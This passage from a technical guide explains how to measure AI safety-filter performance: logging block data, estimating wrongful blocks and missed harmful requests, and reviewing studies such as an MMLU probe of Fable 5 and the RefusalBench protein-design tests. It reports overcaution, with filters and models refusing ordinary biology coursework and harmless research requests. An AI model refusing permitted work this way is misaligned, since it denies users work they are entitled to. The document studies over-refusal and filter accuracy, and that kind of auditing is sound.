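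The Gemini API, Google's more direct route for developers, returns less information about a block. Its newer Interactions version returns an HTTP 400 error with a code and a message, but no harm category or probability. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` mean that the filter blocked the input, while `safety` can refer to either the input or the answer. Google AI Studio, the company's web tool, does show the category and probability when a developer hovers over the "Content blocked" message, but the developer's software can't log them.

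Some of these codes cover problems other than dangerous content. Google also lists `recitation` for copyright problems and `language` for unsupported languages. A deployer that counted every blocked generation as a safety block would include these too.

A request to a model can also pass through more than one company's filters. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a Google classifier that checks requests to Claude for images of child sexual abuse, separately from Anthropic's filters. A block on that platform may therefore come from Google rather than Anthropic.

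### The vendors compared

The OpenAI row in the table covers the company's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI ask customers to include a request ID in at least some complaints to their support teams. The other vendors return IDs that might serve the same purpose, but they don't mention appeals in their descriptions of these fields.

| Vendor | Block distinct from model refusal | Category | Severity or score | Input or output stage | Serving model | Filter version | ID for an appeal | Monitoring without blocking |
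|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with possible gaps in Managed Agents | Yes, may be null | No | No, only whether output had begun | Yes, including fallbacks | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes for errors with a code | `cyber_policy` for cyber | No | No | No automatic fallback described | No | Yes, if available | Only through separate moderation scores |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Yes | Severity | Yes | Yes | No | Response ID, appeal use unstated | Yes |
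| Google, Gemini API | Yes | Broad reason only | No | For some codes | On successful responses | No | None in the error object | No |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Yes for adjustable filters | Probability and severity | Yes | Yes | Follows model version for adjustable filters | Response ID, appeal use unstated | Yes, with restricted access |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | Yes | Confidence | Yes | Not in the top-level trace | None in the top-level trace | Trace ID, appeal use unstated | Yes |

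Microsoft rates how severe the content is, Amazon rates how confident the filter is, and Google Cloud rates both. A "medium" from one vendor therefore can't be compared with a "medium" from another, and averaging ratings across vendors gives an auditor a meaningless number.

The vendors that return the most detail do so for filters against ordinary offensive content. Neither customers nor attackers get a score from the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

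### What the deployer should log

A deployer can make up for some of the missing data by keeping its own record of every request. The record needs to include requests that pass, because the deployer can't calculate any rate from blocks alone.

| Field | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|
| Date and time, with time zone | When block rates change, and how long a restriction lasts |
| Request and response IDs | Which case to report to the vendor, and which alerts belong to it |
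| Vendor, platform and API | Differences between filters, and gaps in their coverage |
| Model the application wanted, and model that answered | Fallbacks and turns lost to sticky routing |
| List of attempts and retries | Whether ten errors are ten tasks or one task tried ten times |
| Raw status, stop reason and error code | Blocks, separately from outages, copyright stops and account restrictions |
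| Category, exact message and any ratings | Which kinds of content the filter blocks, and how close a rated answer came to a threshold |
| Filter settings and data retention terms | Whether the deployer's own settings explain a difference |
| Stage, output tokens and time to first token | Blocks before and during an answer, and possible delays for extra checks |
| Pseudonymous user, session and task IDs | Rates per user, session and task |
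| Version of the deployer's instructions and tools | Whether the deployer caused a change in blocks |
| Whether the model itself declined in its text | Model refusals, separately from blocks |
| Text of the request and any answer, including files and search results | Whether a block was wrongful, once reviewers have labelled it |
| Whether the user's task was completed | What a block cost the user |

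The deployer's software should save the vendor's codes exactly as they arrive and store its interpretation of them in a separate column. If the deployer later learns that some `cyber_policy` errors were account restrictions, it can then reclassify them. The software should also distinguish a null category sent by the vendor from a category that the software failed to record, because only the null is evidence about the vendor's filter.

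The text is the most sensitive field and the hardest to do without. A deployer that can't keep all of it could store only the text of every block and of a random sample of passes, encrypt it, and delete it after review. Under zero data retention the vendor may have no copy, so once the deployer deletes its own there may be nothing left to judge. The user ID can be a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for each person, and can also serve as the safety identifier. OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or sessions, so the application has to send the code each time.

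With these fields, a deployer whose blocks double in a week can start to find out why. It first checks whether its own instructions or tools changed, then whether one user or retry loop accounts for most of the increase. If neither explains it, the deployer can compare similar requests from before and after the jump. A rise in blocks among those requests suggests that the filter is the cause, but doesn't prove it, because requests that look alike to the deployer may differ in ways that affect the classifier's decision.

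### What no vendor supplies

A version number would make that comparison much stronger, but none of the five vendors documents a response field that gives a separate version for the classifier that made the decision. Google Cloud comes closest. It states that its adjustable filters have no versions apart from the model's and that it doesn't update them for a model it has already released, so the `modelVersion` field in each response also identifies the filter. If blocks by an adjustable filter double while that field and the deployer's settings stay the same, then under Google's update policy, a new filter can't be the cause. Google makes no such promise there about the filters that customers can't adjust.

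OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated model, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and one called "latest", so a deployer can specify which moderation model it wants. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the moderation service and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Neither model name identifies the filter behind a `cyber_policy` error.

The vendors also don't document any alert or response field that shows customers when a classifier or its threshold changes. Anthropic publishes blog posts, and OpenAI warns generally that its enforcement criteria may change, but neither provides a value that software can check. In a forum thread titled *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user with a year's experience of the tool complained that it had begun blocking harmless prompts one after another. One complaint is poor evidence that the filter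 changed, but the user had no version number to check.

For cyber and biology blocks, vendors also don't identify the passage that triggered the filter. This matters most for agents, which may read dozens of files and web pages before a block. To find and remove the page responsible, a deployer has to rerun the task with different pages left out, and those repeated attempts may look like probing to the vendor.

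## Measuring wrongful blocks

Anyone with a complete log can estimate how many blocks were wrongful by labelling a random sample of them. A deployer with little traffic, or one comparing vendors, can instead send prompts it knows are harmless and count how many the filter blocks. Labelling the log gives a rate for real users. A test with harmless prompts is easier for others to repeat, but the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester picks.

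### Sampling the blocks in a log

Suppose an auditor has the log for the whole hypothetical month, which contains 690 blocks. (A deployer can follow the same steps with its own, smaller log.) The auditor removes entries that aren't blocks, such as account restrictions, and has a computer pick 150 of the 690 at random. The latest blocks, or the ones users complained about, would be quicker to collect but may differ from the rest. Reviewers label the 150 under the written rubric and judge 108 of them, or 72%, wrongful.

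Another random sample would have given a slightly different share, so the auditor also needs a confidence interval. A good choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the share in the sample, n the number of cases labelled, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.72 and n = 150, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 79%. If auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. Multiplying both ends by 690 gives 444 to 542 wrongful blocks. The true number in the example is 500.

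Many textbooks use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It gives a similar answer here but fails when p is near 0% or 100%. If reviewers found no wrongful blocks among 45 cases, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 45 cases cannot prove that errors never happen.

Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of allowed requests. Nobody knows it exactly because nobody has counted the misses, but even 10,000 undiscovered misses would change it by only 1%. The estimated rate is 497 ÷ 999,800, or about 0.050%, with an interval from 0.044% to 0.054%.

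A figure based on only 150 labels can be this precise because every wrongful block is among the 690 blocked requests, so reviewers can ignore the other 999,310. A random sample of 150 requests from the whole log would probably have contained no blocks.

The auditor can learn more by stratifying the sample, which here means drawing from each category separately and in proportion to its size.

| Category | Blocks | Sampled | Judged wrongful | Wrongful share (95% interval) | Estimated wrongful blocks |
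|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 368 | 80 | 69 | 86% (77–92%) | 317 |
| Cybersecurity | 276 | 60 | 34 | 57% (44–68%) | 156 |
| Other | 46 | 10 | 5 | 50% (24–76%) | 23 |
| Total | 690 | 150 | 108 | 72% (64–79%) | 497 |

The last column adds up to 496 because of rounding. The biology filter clearly has the higher wrongful share, but ten cases are far too few to estimate the share for the "other" category. The auditor could label all 46 of those blocks. If reviewers judged 25 of them wrongful, the totals would be 128 wrongful blocks out of 186 labelled, or 69%. That figure is too low, because the small category now makes up a quarter of the sample but only 7% of all blocks. The auditor should instead add up the estimates for each category, 317 + 156 + 25, and divide by 690, which gives 72% again.

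Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels, or about 600, and at that point the auditor might as well label all 690. The formula also assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole. Here the sample is 150 of 690, more than a fifth, so correcting for this would narrow the interval to about 65–78%.

A more serious problem is that blocks cluster by customer. Without the biology-software company that accounts for 300 of the 500 wrongful blocks, the wrongful share would be 200 out of 390, or 51%, far outside the interval. The interval describes this month's blocks and shouldn't be used to forecast a month with different customers. An auditor who wants a forecast can use a bootstrap, which means drawing customers at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the share from all of their blocks, and doing this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results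 shows how much the share depends on who happened to be a customer. A deployer can do the same with its users.

None of these intervals includes disagreement between reviewers, so the range from the disputed cases belongs beside them.

### What wrongful blocks cost

A wrongful block can stop a user's work for the day, or it can switch the user to a fallback model with a barely noticeable effect. To measure the harm, the deployer checks whether the user finished the task and, if a fallback model answered, how good its answer was.

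The security company had 200 blocks, 120 of them wrongful under the vendor's policy. The fallback model answered 85% of the company's blocked requests. If that rate also holds for the wrongful blocks, it answered 102 of the 120. If each block affected a different task, and the requested model normally completes 90% of such tasks and the fallback model 80%, the company's users would have completed 108 tasks without the filter but completed about 82 with it. The fallback model therefore prevented about three quarters of the potential loss, leaving about 26 fewer tasks completed.

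The 90% is the weak part of this calculation. Nobody can observe how the requested model would have done on the blocked tasks, so the deployer has to estimate the figure from similar tasks that the filter allowed.

Benchmark companies faced the same question when they tested Fable 5, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter describes in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when it accepted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure. On questions like these, a science app would have lost 40% of its correct answers without the fallback, but few with it. Across Vals AI's whole index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of the tasks had little to do with biology or cybersecurity.

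On longer tasks, fallback models make up for less of the harm from blocks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older set of technical tasks. Counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, so 16 of them (70%) had succeeded. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 86% of the tasks it did alone. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for tasks that involved the fallback model. The blocked tasks may also have been harder, so neither gap cleanly measures the loss from switching models.

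Leaving blocked tasks out of a comparison can hide the effect of wrongful blocks entirely. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points to Opus 4.8's 92.0. But Fable 5 had refused 26 other tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. If those refusals were scored as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would be ahead unless it did very badly on those 26 tasks.

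Customers also pay for some wrongful blocks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for biology blocks even when they come before any output, but not for cybersecurity blocks at that stage. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and apply in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but it doesn't give those rates. If a fallback model answers, the customer pays for that answer separately.

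### The Fable 5 exam-question probe

Test prompts work best with a control model, a second model that receives the same prompts. If both models fail, the cause may be the prompts or the testing software, but if only the tested model fails, its filter is the likely cause.

In June 2026 an individual published a small study of this kind, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, taking the first 15 from each of eight subjects. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics served as a baseline where no block could be justified. High-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine were close to topics that the filter guards. The tester expected the filter to react to virology and computer security.

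Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A block produced an error message that mentioned the usage policy, so a script could count the blocks without anyone interpreting the answers. The control, Opus 4.8, received the same questions in the same way and answered all 120.

| Subject | Fable 5 blocks | Share | 95% Wilson interval | Opus 4.8 blocks |
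|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% | 0 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% | 0 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 36% | | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium. The study is strong evidence that the filter was blocking ordinary biology coursework, since even the low end of the interval for the block rate on high-school biology questions is 80%. That fits Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries at launch.

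The study highlights that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology. But with only 15 questions per subject, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the underlying rates were the same. The computer security result doesn't show that the cybersecurity filter was accurate in general, because the questions tested knowledge and the filter may react mainly to requests for code or practical tasks.

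The 36% figure depends on the mix of subjects. With only mathematics questions, the result would have been 0%, and with only high-school biology it would have been 100%. Other testers of Fable 5 got very different figures that same month. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, and Vals AI found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures can all be correct because each describes a different set of requests.

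A deployer can reweight the results to match its own traffic. Say 1% of its requests are about biology, at the level of high-school coursework, and the rest resemble the mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions. The expected false positive rate is then

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0% = 1%.

That figure is very uncertain, though it looks much more useful than 36%. Zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. At the low ends of both intervals, the deployer's rate would be 0.01 × 80% = 0.8%. At the high ends, it would be 1% + 0.99 × 7.9%, or about 8.8%. A deployer with 10,000 requests a month would therefore see between 80 and 880 wrongful blocks. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 99% of traffic that the study barely tested.

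More test prompts would narrow this range, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate on ordinary requests is below 0.05% would take about 7,700 harmless prompts without a single block. Measuring rare errors in ordinary traffic takes far less work by labelling logged blocks. Test prompts are better for finding topics where a filter fails often, which can take as few as 15 questions.

The author warned that the rates were a snapshot, and later filter updates made them out of date. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026 and then said users should see far fewer fallbacks on educational biology questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained among the topics the filter sends to a weaker model. If someone reran the 120 questions, the rate would probably fall most for high-school biology. The June results are still a useful baseline for that comparison.

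### Outside audits of moderation services

Larger studies have tested commercial moderation services, which rate content such as hate speech and let customers decide what to do with it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of these services in 2024, using four datasets of social media comments and similar text. Each dataset was half hateful and half harmless, according to earlier labels. The table shows the share of harmless text that each service flagged.

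| Service | ToxiGen: subtle, largely machine-written | Social Bias Inference Corpus: subtle, human-written | Civil Comments: long comments | HateXplain: short, explicit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 12.9% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 32.0% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 9.0% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
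| Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw | 1.2% | 21.8% | 3.3% | 42.3% |

Google's service flagged a larger share of harmless text than any other service on every dataset. The best service varied by dataset, though, and Perspective flagged from 1.2% to 42.3% of harmless text. A customer choosing a service from one dataset's results could easily pick the wrong one for its own users.

Hartmann and colleagues also looked for causes by swapping the names of social groups in otherwise identical neutral sentences and measuring which words raised the scores. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They also tended to flag slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed and replies that argued against hatred. In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the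 flags were wrong.

Some of these errors come from where the threshold is set. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services' scores often separated hateful from harmless text better than their yes-or-no decisions did, so a deployer may be able to reduce wrongful flags by changing only the threshold.

The same kind of filter can look too strict on one test and too lax on another. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters, including products from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. They generated unsafe examples from real safety policies, then rewrote them to make safe ones on the same topics. They concluded that filters generally tend more towards missing unsafe content than flagging safe content. On social media content, the filters caught 47.9% of unsafe examples on average, and 70.1% of their flags were correct. Even so, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples,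 a filter with exactly those averages would wrongly flag about 20% of the safe ones.

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters on prompts and on AI models' written reasoning and final answers, and its results suggest the opposite for some of the same products. Google's ShieldGemma filters wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the smaller ShieldGemma model caught only 2.6% of unsafe messages in one social media category. Whether a filter is too strict depends on the content as well as the filter, and neither benchmark can settle that for a particular deployer.

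### Over-refusal benchmarks

Other tests measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The best known are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. Researchers mostly use them on models, so many of the published rates are for model refusals rather than filter blocks.

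They can also test a filter by itself. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. Llama Guard rejected 22 of the OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of the AlpacaEval prompts (1.4%). The confidence intervals overlap, so the tricky OR-Bench prompts may not have been much harder for this classifier. Two other filters rejected one and three of the 1,805 prompts, but they also stopped fewer attacks, and a filter can easily achieve a low false positive rate by blocking very little.

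Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built a more careful comparison for biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or an even more tightly regulated pathogen. They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026. Refusal rates on the harmless versions ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

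The matched design lets us tell caution from good judgement. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless requests and 95.3% of the most sensitive ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% and 81.7%. Youden's J, the second rate minus the first, is 0.04 for Kimi and 0.79 for Grok. Ranking the models by refusal rate alone would make Kimi look safer. J is also an imperfect measure here, because many of the most sensitive requests had a legitimate research purpose and refusing them isn't necessarily right.

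These figures combine model refusals with filter blocks. Indirect evidence suggests that filters caused most of the refusals on Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of the general instructions that accompany each request. Refusal rates on the two Anthropic models they tested varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while rates on three other companies' models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A separate filter would be less sensitive to such instructions than a model that reads and follows them.

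Adding context to a prompt can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority, which one might expect to reduce refusals. A deployer should run any benchmark with the same instructions that its product uses, because results for the model without them may not apply to the product.

### Differences between languages

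Most over-refusal tests are in English. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Pierre-Yves (2025) complained that the filter blocked harmless text much more often in French. The filter rated one instruction, to ask users whether they preferred the formal or informal "you", as medium-severity sexual content. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter might be more sensitive in French, but neither of them gave any error rates.

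An auditor can check such a complaint by testing translations of the same text. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, did this for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud and abuse in messages. A company working for the vendor paid for the study, but Tuzhykov designed and ran it. AI models wrote all 2,332 test cases. The service flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian texts, an apparent threefold difference.

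Without the translations, a reader could have blamed the language for wrongful flags on the original Ukrainian texts that may have come from a flaw in the test. On 238 English texts and their Ukrainian translations, the service was right on only the English version 4 times and on only the Ukrainian version 7 times, a difference that chance easily explains. All seven wrongful flags on the original Ukrainian texts were on harmful messages with small edits meant to make them harmless, and those edits may have left some of the harm in.

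A filter can also have few wrongful flags in another language because it processes that language poorly. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation model caught 59.74% of unsafe prompts in English but only 29.4% in Southeast Asian languages. A deployer should check both wrongful flags and missed unsafe prompts before deciding that a filter works well in a language.

Refusal counts can also be inaccurate across languages. The original OR-Bench software detects refusals by matching English phrases, so it would miss a refusal in French. The legal study added French and German phrases taken from the models' responses. Filters that return an error code avoid this problem.

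### Catching a change in the filter

A deployer can detect changes in a filter by sending a fixed set of harmless prompts on a regular schedule, keeping the model, API, settings and instructions the same. Results for prompts far from the filter's topics, such as those about holiday plans, will almost never change, so the set should include many prompts close to those topics, some of which the filter currently blocks.

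Suppose a deployer sends 200 such prompts in March and again in April. The filter blocks 6 the first time and 17 the second.

| | Passed in April | Blocked in April |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in March | 181 | 13 |
| Blocked in March | 2 | 4 |

McNemar's test uses only the 15 prompts whose result changed. If the filter is the same and the changes are random, each prompt is equally likely to switch in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 13 out of 15 would switch in the same direction is about 0.7%, so the deployer has good evidence of a change. For larger numbers there is a convenient approximation. With b prompts newly blocked and c newly passed,

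χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Weidener and colleagues used this test on successive versions of Claude Opus. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three attempts switched to a refusal and three switched away from one, which is no evidence of change. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 switched to a refusal and one switched away, giving χ² = 107. They sent each prompt five times, so those 112 results weren't independent. Counting each prompt once is safer and still gives 23 new refusals, 21 of them on harmless requests, and no reversals.

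Some switching between decisions is normal even when the filter stays the same. When Tuzhykov ran the same 2,332 cases three times on one version of Tuteliq's service, 3.2% of them got a different decision at least once. A deployer should therefore run its prompts two or three times at the start to measure this variation.

Unlike the five large vendors' filters, Tuteliq's service also reports a version identifier. The day after the main tests, the identifier showed a new version, and Tuzhykov ran the cases again. 13 harmless cases gained a flag and 3 lost one, compared with 2 and 3 between two runs on the old version. The difference can't be attributed to the update alone, because in the later run Tuzhykov also told the service where most of the conversations had taken place. Isolating an update's effect requires keeping the test the same.

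More frequent testing produces more false alarms. A deployer that tests daily and reacts to every result significant at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Weekly tests with a 1% threshold would produce about one every two years, but might take longer to detect a real change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the same trade-off for detecting model changes, where the price of queries also matters.

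A jump in blocks could also come from a change in the model, since some filters read the model's answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored the probabilities that models assigned to words and identified 37 suspected unannounced changes across 29 model services. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of ordinary text from different dates, which works even if the vendor doesn't return probabilities. If the text looks the same as before but blocks have doubled, the filter is the more likely cause.

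Comparing platforms can also help. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. In the interim, a deployer could have sent the same prompts to Anthropic and to one of the other platforms. If a difference in results appeared on August 6 and disappeared when the other platform received the update, that would have been strong evidence that the classifier caused it.

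Task scores can show how much a filter change reduces a model's performance, but they show the cause less clearly. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compared the model before and after its return in July 2026 with stricter cybersecurity safeguards. On tasks that involved diagnosing faults from a running system's data, the success rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a separate set of 480 agent tasks, the number solved fell only from 246 to 243. A deployer that tested only the second kind of task would have concluded that the new safeguards did not reduce performance.

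A filter change can also remove wrongful blocks, and a deployer still needs to know about it. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), an employee of LG Electronics told Microsoft that a Korean request for the latest IT news used to be blocked as highly violent but now passed with a low rating. The employee asked whether the filter had become more accurate or just weaker. In its published reply, Microsoft described a settings check but didn't say whether the filter had changed. Regular tests with harmless prompts would have narrowed down when the result changed, but finding out whether the filter had become more accurate or weaker would also have required testing prompts that it ought to block.

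## Measuring harmful requests that the filter missed

Misses are harder to find than wrongful blocks, which leave a record and often annoy the user. A miss looks just like a correct pass in the log, and the person who got a forbidden answer has no reason to complain. In the hypothetical month, the 10 misses are among the 999,310 requests that the filter let through.

### What a random sample can show

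Labelling a random sample worked well for measuring wrongful blocks but is almost useless for measuring misses. If reviewers read 3,000 of the passed requests, the sample will contain 3,000 × 10 ÷ 999,310 = 0.03 misses on average, so about 97 times out of 100 they will find none.

Finding no misses in the sample still limits how many there could be. If a share q of the passed requests were misses, the chance of seeing none in a sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. For 3,000 requests the bound is 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the filter missed no more than about 1,000 requests. But the month had only 200 forbidden requests in total. Given 190 correct blocks, a range of zero to 1,000 misses puts the miss rate anywhere from 0% to 84%.

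Reviewers would have to read about 259,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 misses. At a minute each, that would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

Labelling mistakes would also outnumber the real misses. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the reported violations are false. Misses in the hypothetical month are a hundred times rarer than those violations, so with the same labelling error rate, about 99% of the reported misses would be false.

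A standard correction exists:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f),

where f is the labeller's false positive rate and r the share of real violations it catches. It only helps if the auditor knows f very precisely. If f could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.11%, that alone leaves an uncertainty of about 200 requests, when the auditor is looking for 10.

### Running a second detector over the traffic

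A better approach is to review requests that are more likely to be misses. The vendor runs a second automatic detector for forbidden content over the whole month's traffic, and people review the requests that it flags but the filter passed. Suppose there are 1,000 such requests and reviewers confirm that 8 are misses. A random sample of 1,000 passed requests would contain 0.01 misses on average.

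The filter missed at least 8 harmful requests, so its miss rate was at least 8 ÷ (190 + 8) = 4%. This minimum would be too high if reviewers mistook harmless requests for harmful ones. If they wrongly marked 1% of the 992 harmless requests as harmful, they would report about 18 misses instead of 8, so a second person should check every supposed miss against the rubric.

A second detector can be slower and more thorough than the filter because no user is waiting for its result. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic reported using "more powerful offline classifiers" alongside its real-time ones to identify jailbreaks. An offline detector can also process a whole session, including requests the user made after the live filter ran.

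If the detector flags too many requests to review, the vendor can sample them by risk. Pinterest gives riskier content a higher chance of selection, then weights each item by one over that chance so that the estimate represents all views. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores. Reviewers who read 2,500 of these would find 2 misses on average, and each would count as 4. If they also read 500 of the other 989,310 requests and found no misses, the rule of three would still allow for about 5,900 misses there. Sampling by risk finds more misses, but it can't rule out many more among requests that the detector scores low.

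Zero data retention makes all this harder because nobody may read the requests. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a separate AI model could judge a filter's decisions in that situation. They trained or prompted the judge with labelled public data, then tested it on a dataset it hadn't seen. For each filter, the judge with the best overall accuracy found 72% of the wrong decisions by Granite Guardian and 61% of those by Qwen3Guard, both open filters. Some privacy rules forbid even a model from reading the text, so they also tried judges that saw only scrambled numerical representations of it. Those found 14–29% of the errors. The filters in this study were wrong on roughly a third of decisions or more. In the hypothetical month, the filter was wrong on about one decision in 2,000, so a judge with the same accuracy would flag far more correct decisions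 than wrong ones, and nobody could read the requests to tell them apart.

A deployer can run a second detector on its own log, but the log will rarely contain enough forbidden requests to measure how often the filter misses them. If the deployer's traffic resembles the average, 10,000 requests will include about two forbidden ones, and the filter will miss an average of 0.1 of them. Measuring misses is therefore mostly a job for the vendor or someone the vendor gives access to.

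### Estimating what both detectors missed

The second detector found 8 harmful requests that the filter missed, but the auditor also wants to know how many the detector overlooked. Capture-recapture estimates this from the overlap between two searches. Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, according to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012). Software engineers use the same idea to estimate how many defects a team of inspectors has overlooked (*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, 2026).

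The auditor first needs labels for all 690 blocks to know which 190 were correct. Suppose the second detector flags 152 of those 190, plus the 8 misses, for a total of 160.

| | Second detector finds it | Second detector overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks it | 152 | 38 |
| Filter lets it through | 8 | unknown |

The second detector found 152 of the 190 forbidden requests that the filter blocked, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all forbidden requests, its 160 finds are 80% of the total, which must be 200. As a formula,

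estimated total = A × B ÷ both = 190 × 160 ÷ 152 = 200,

where A and B are the numbers that each detector found. The unknown cell is then 38 × 8 ÷ 152 = 2, so the filter missed 10 requests and its miss rate was 5%.

This formula gives no sense of its own uncertainty, and it always puts the unknown cell at zero if the second detector finds nothing new. Webster and Kemp derive an exact average for the number that both searches missed:

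(A − both + 1)(B − both + 1) ÷ (both − 2) = 39 × 9 ÷ 150 ≈ 2.3,

with a standard deviation of 1.8. The filter's misses are then about 10, give or take 2.

Small errors in the lists can greatly change the estimated number of misses, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 8 harmless requests as misses, B would rise to 168 and the estimated total to 210. The total would be only 5% too high, but the estimated number of misses would double to 20. The auditor should also match the two lists by request ID. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' work. In one set of simulations, matching records by exact ID gave 95% intervals that contained the true count about 95% of the time. Matching them by what they described reduced this to 40%.

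### When both detectors overlook the same things

The method assumes that the second detector is as likely to find a forbidden request that the filter missed as one that it blocked. Suppose instead that the two systems learned from similar examples and tend to miss the same requests. The second detector still finds 160 forbidden requests, but the filter blocked 158 of them. The estimated total falls to 190 × 160 ÷ 158 = 192, and the estimated miss rate falls to about 1%, although the true rate is still 5%.

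The margin of error doesn't show how far off the estimate is. Webster and Kemp's formulas now give an estimate of 0.6 requests missed by both detectors, with a standard deviation of 0.9, when the true number is 8. The more the detectors have in common, the better the filter looks and the more precise the estimate seems.

Theodoro found the same failure in an experiment with a known true count. The experiment replayed AI agents' recorded actions on a test system while outages hit two kinds of log at once. The 95% interval estimated from the two logs contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs that passed the experiment's checks. Theodoro then combined the logs into one list and used a different kind of source, the system's final state (such as its changed records), as the second list. With these lists, the same formula gave an interval that contained the true count in 250 of the 277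 runs.

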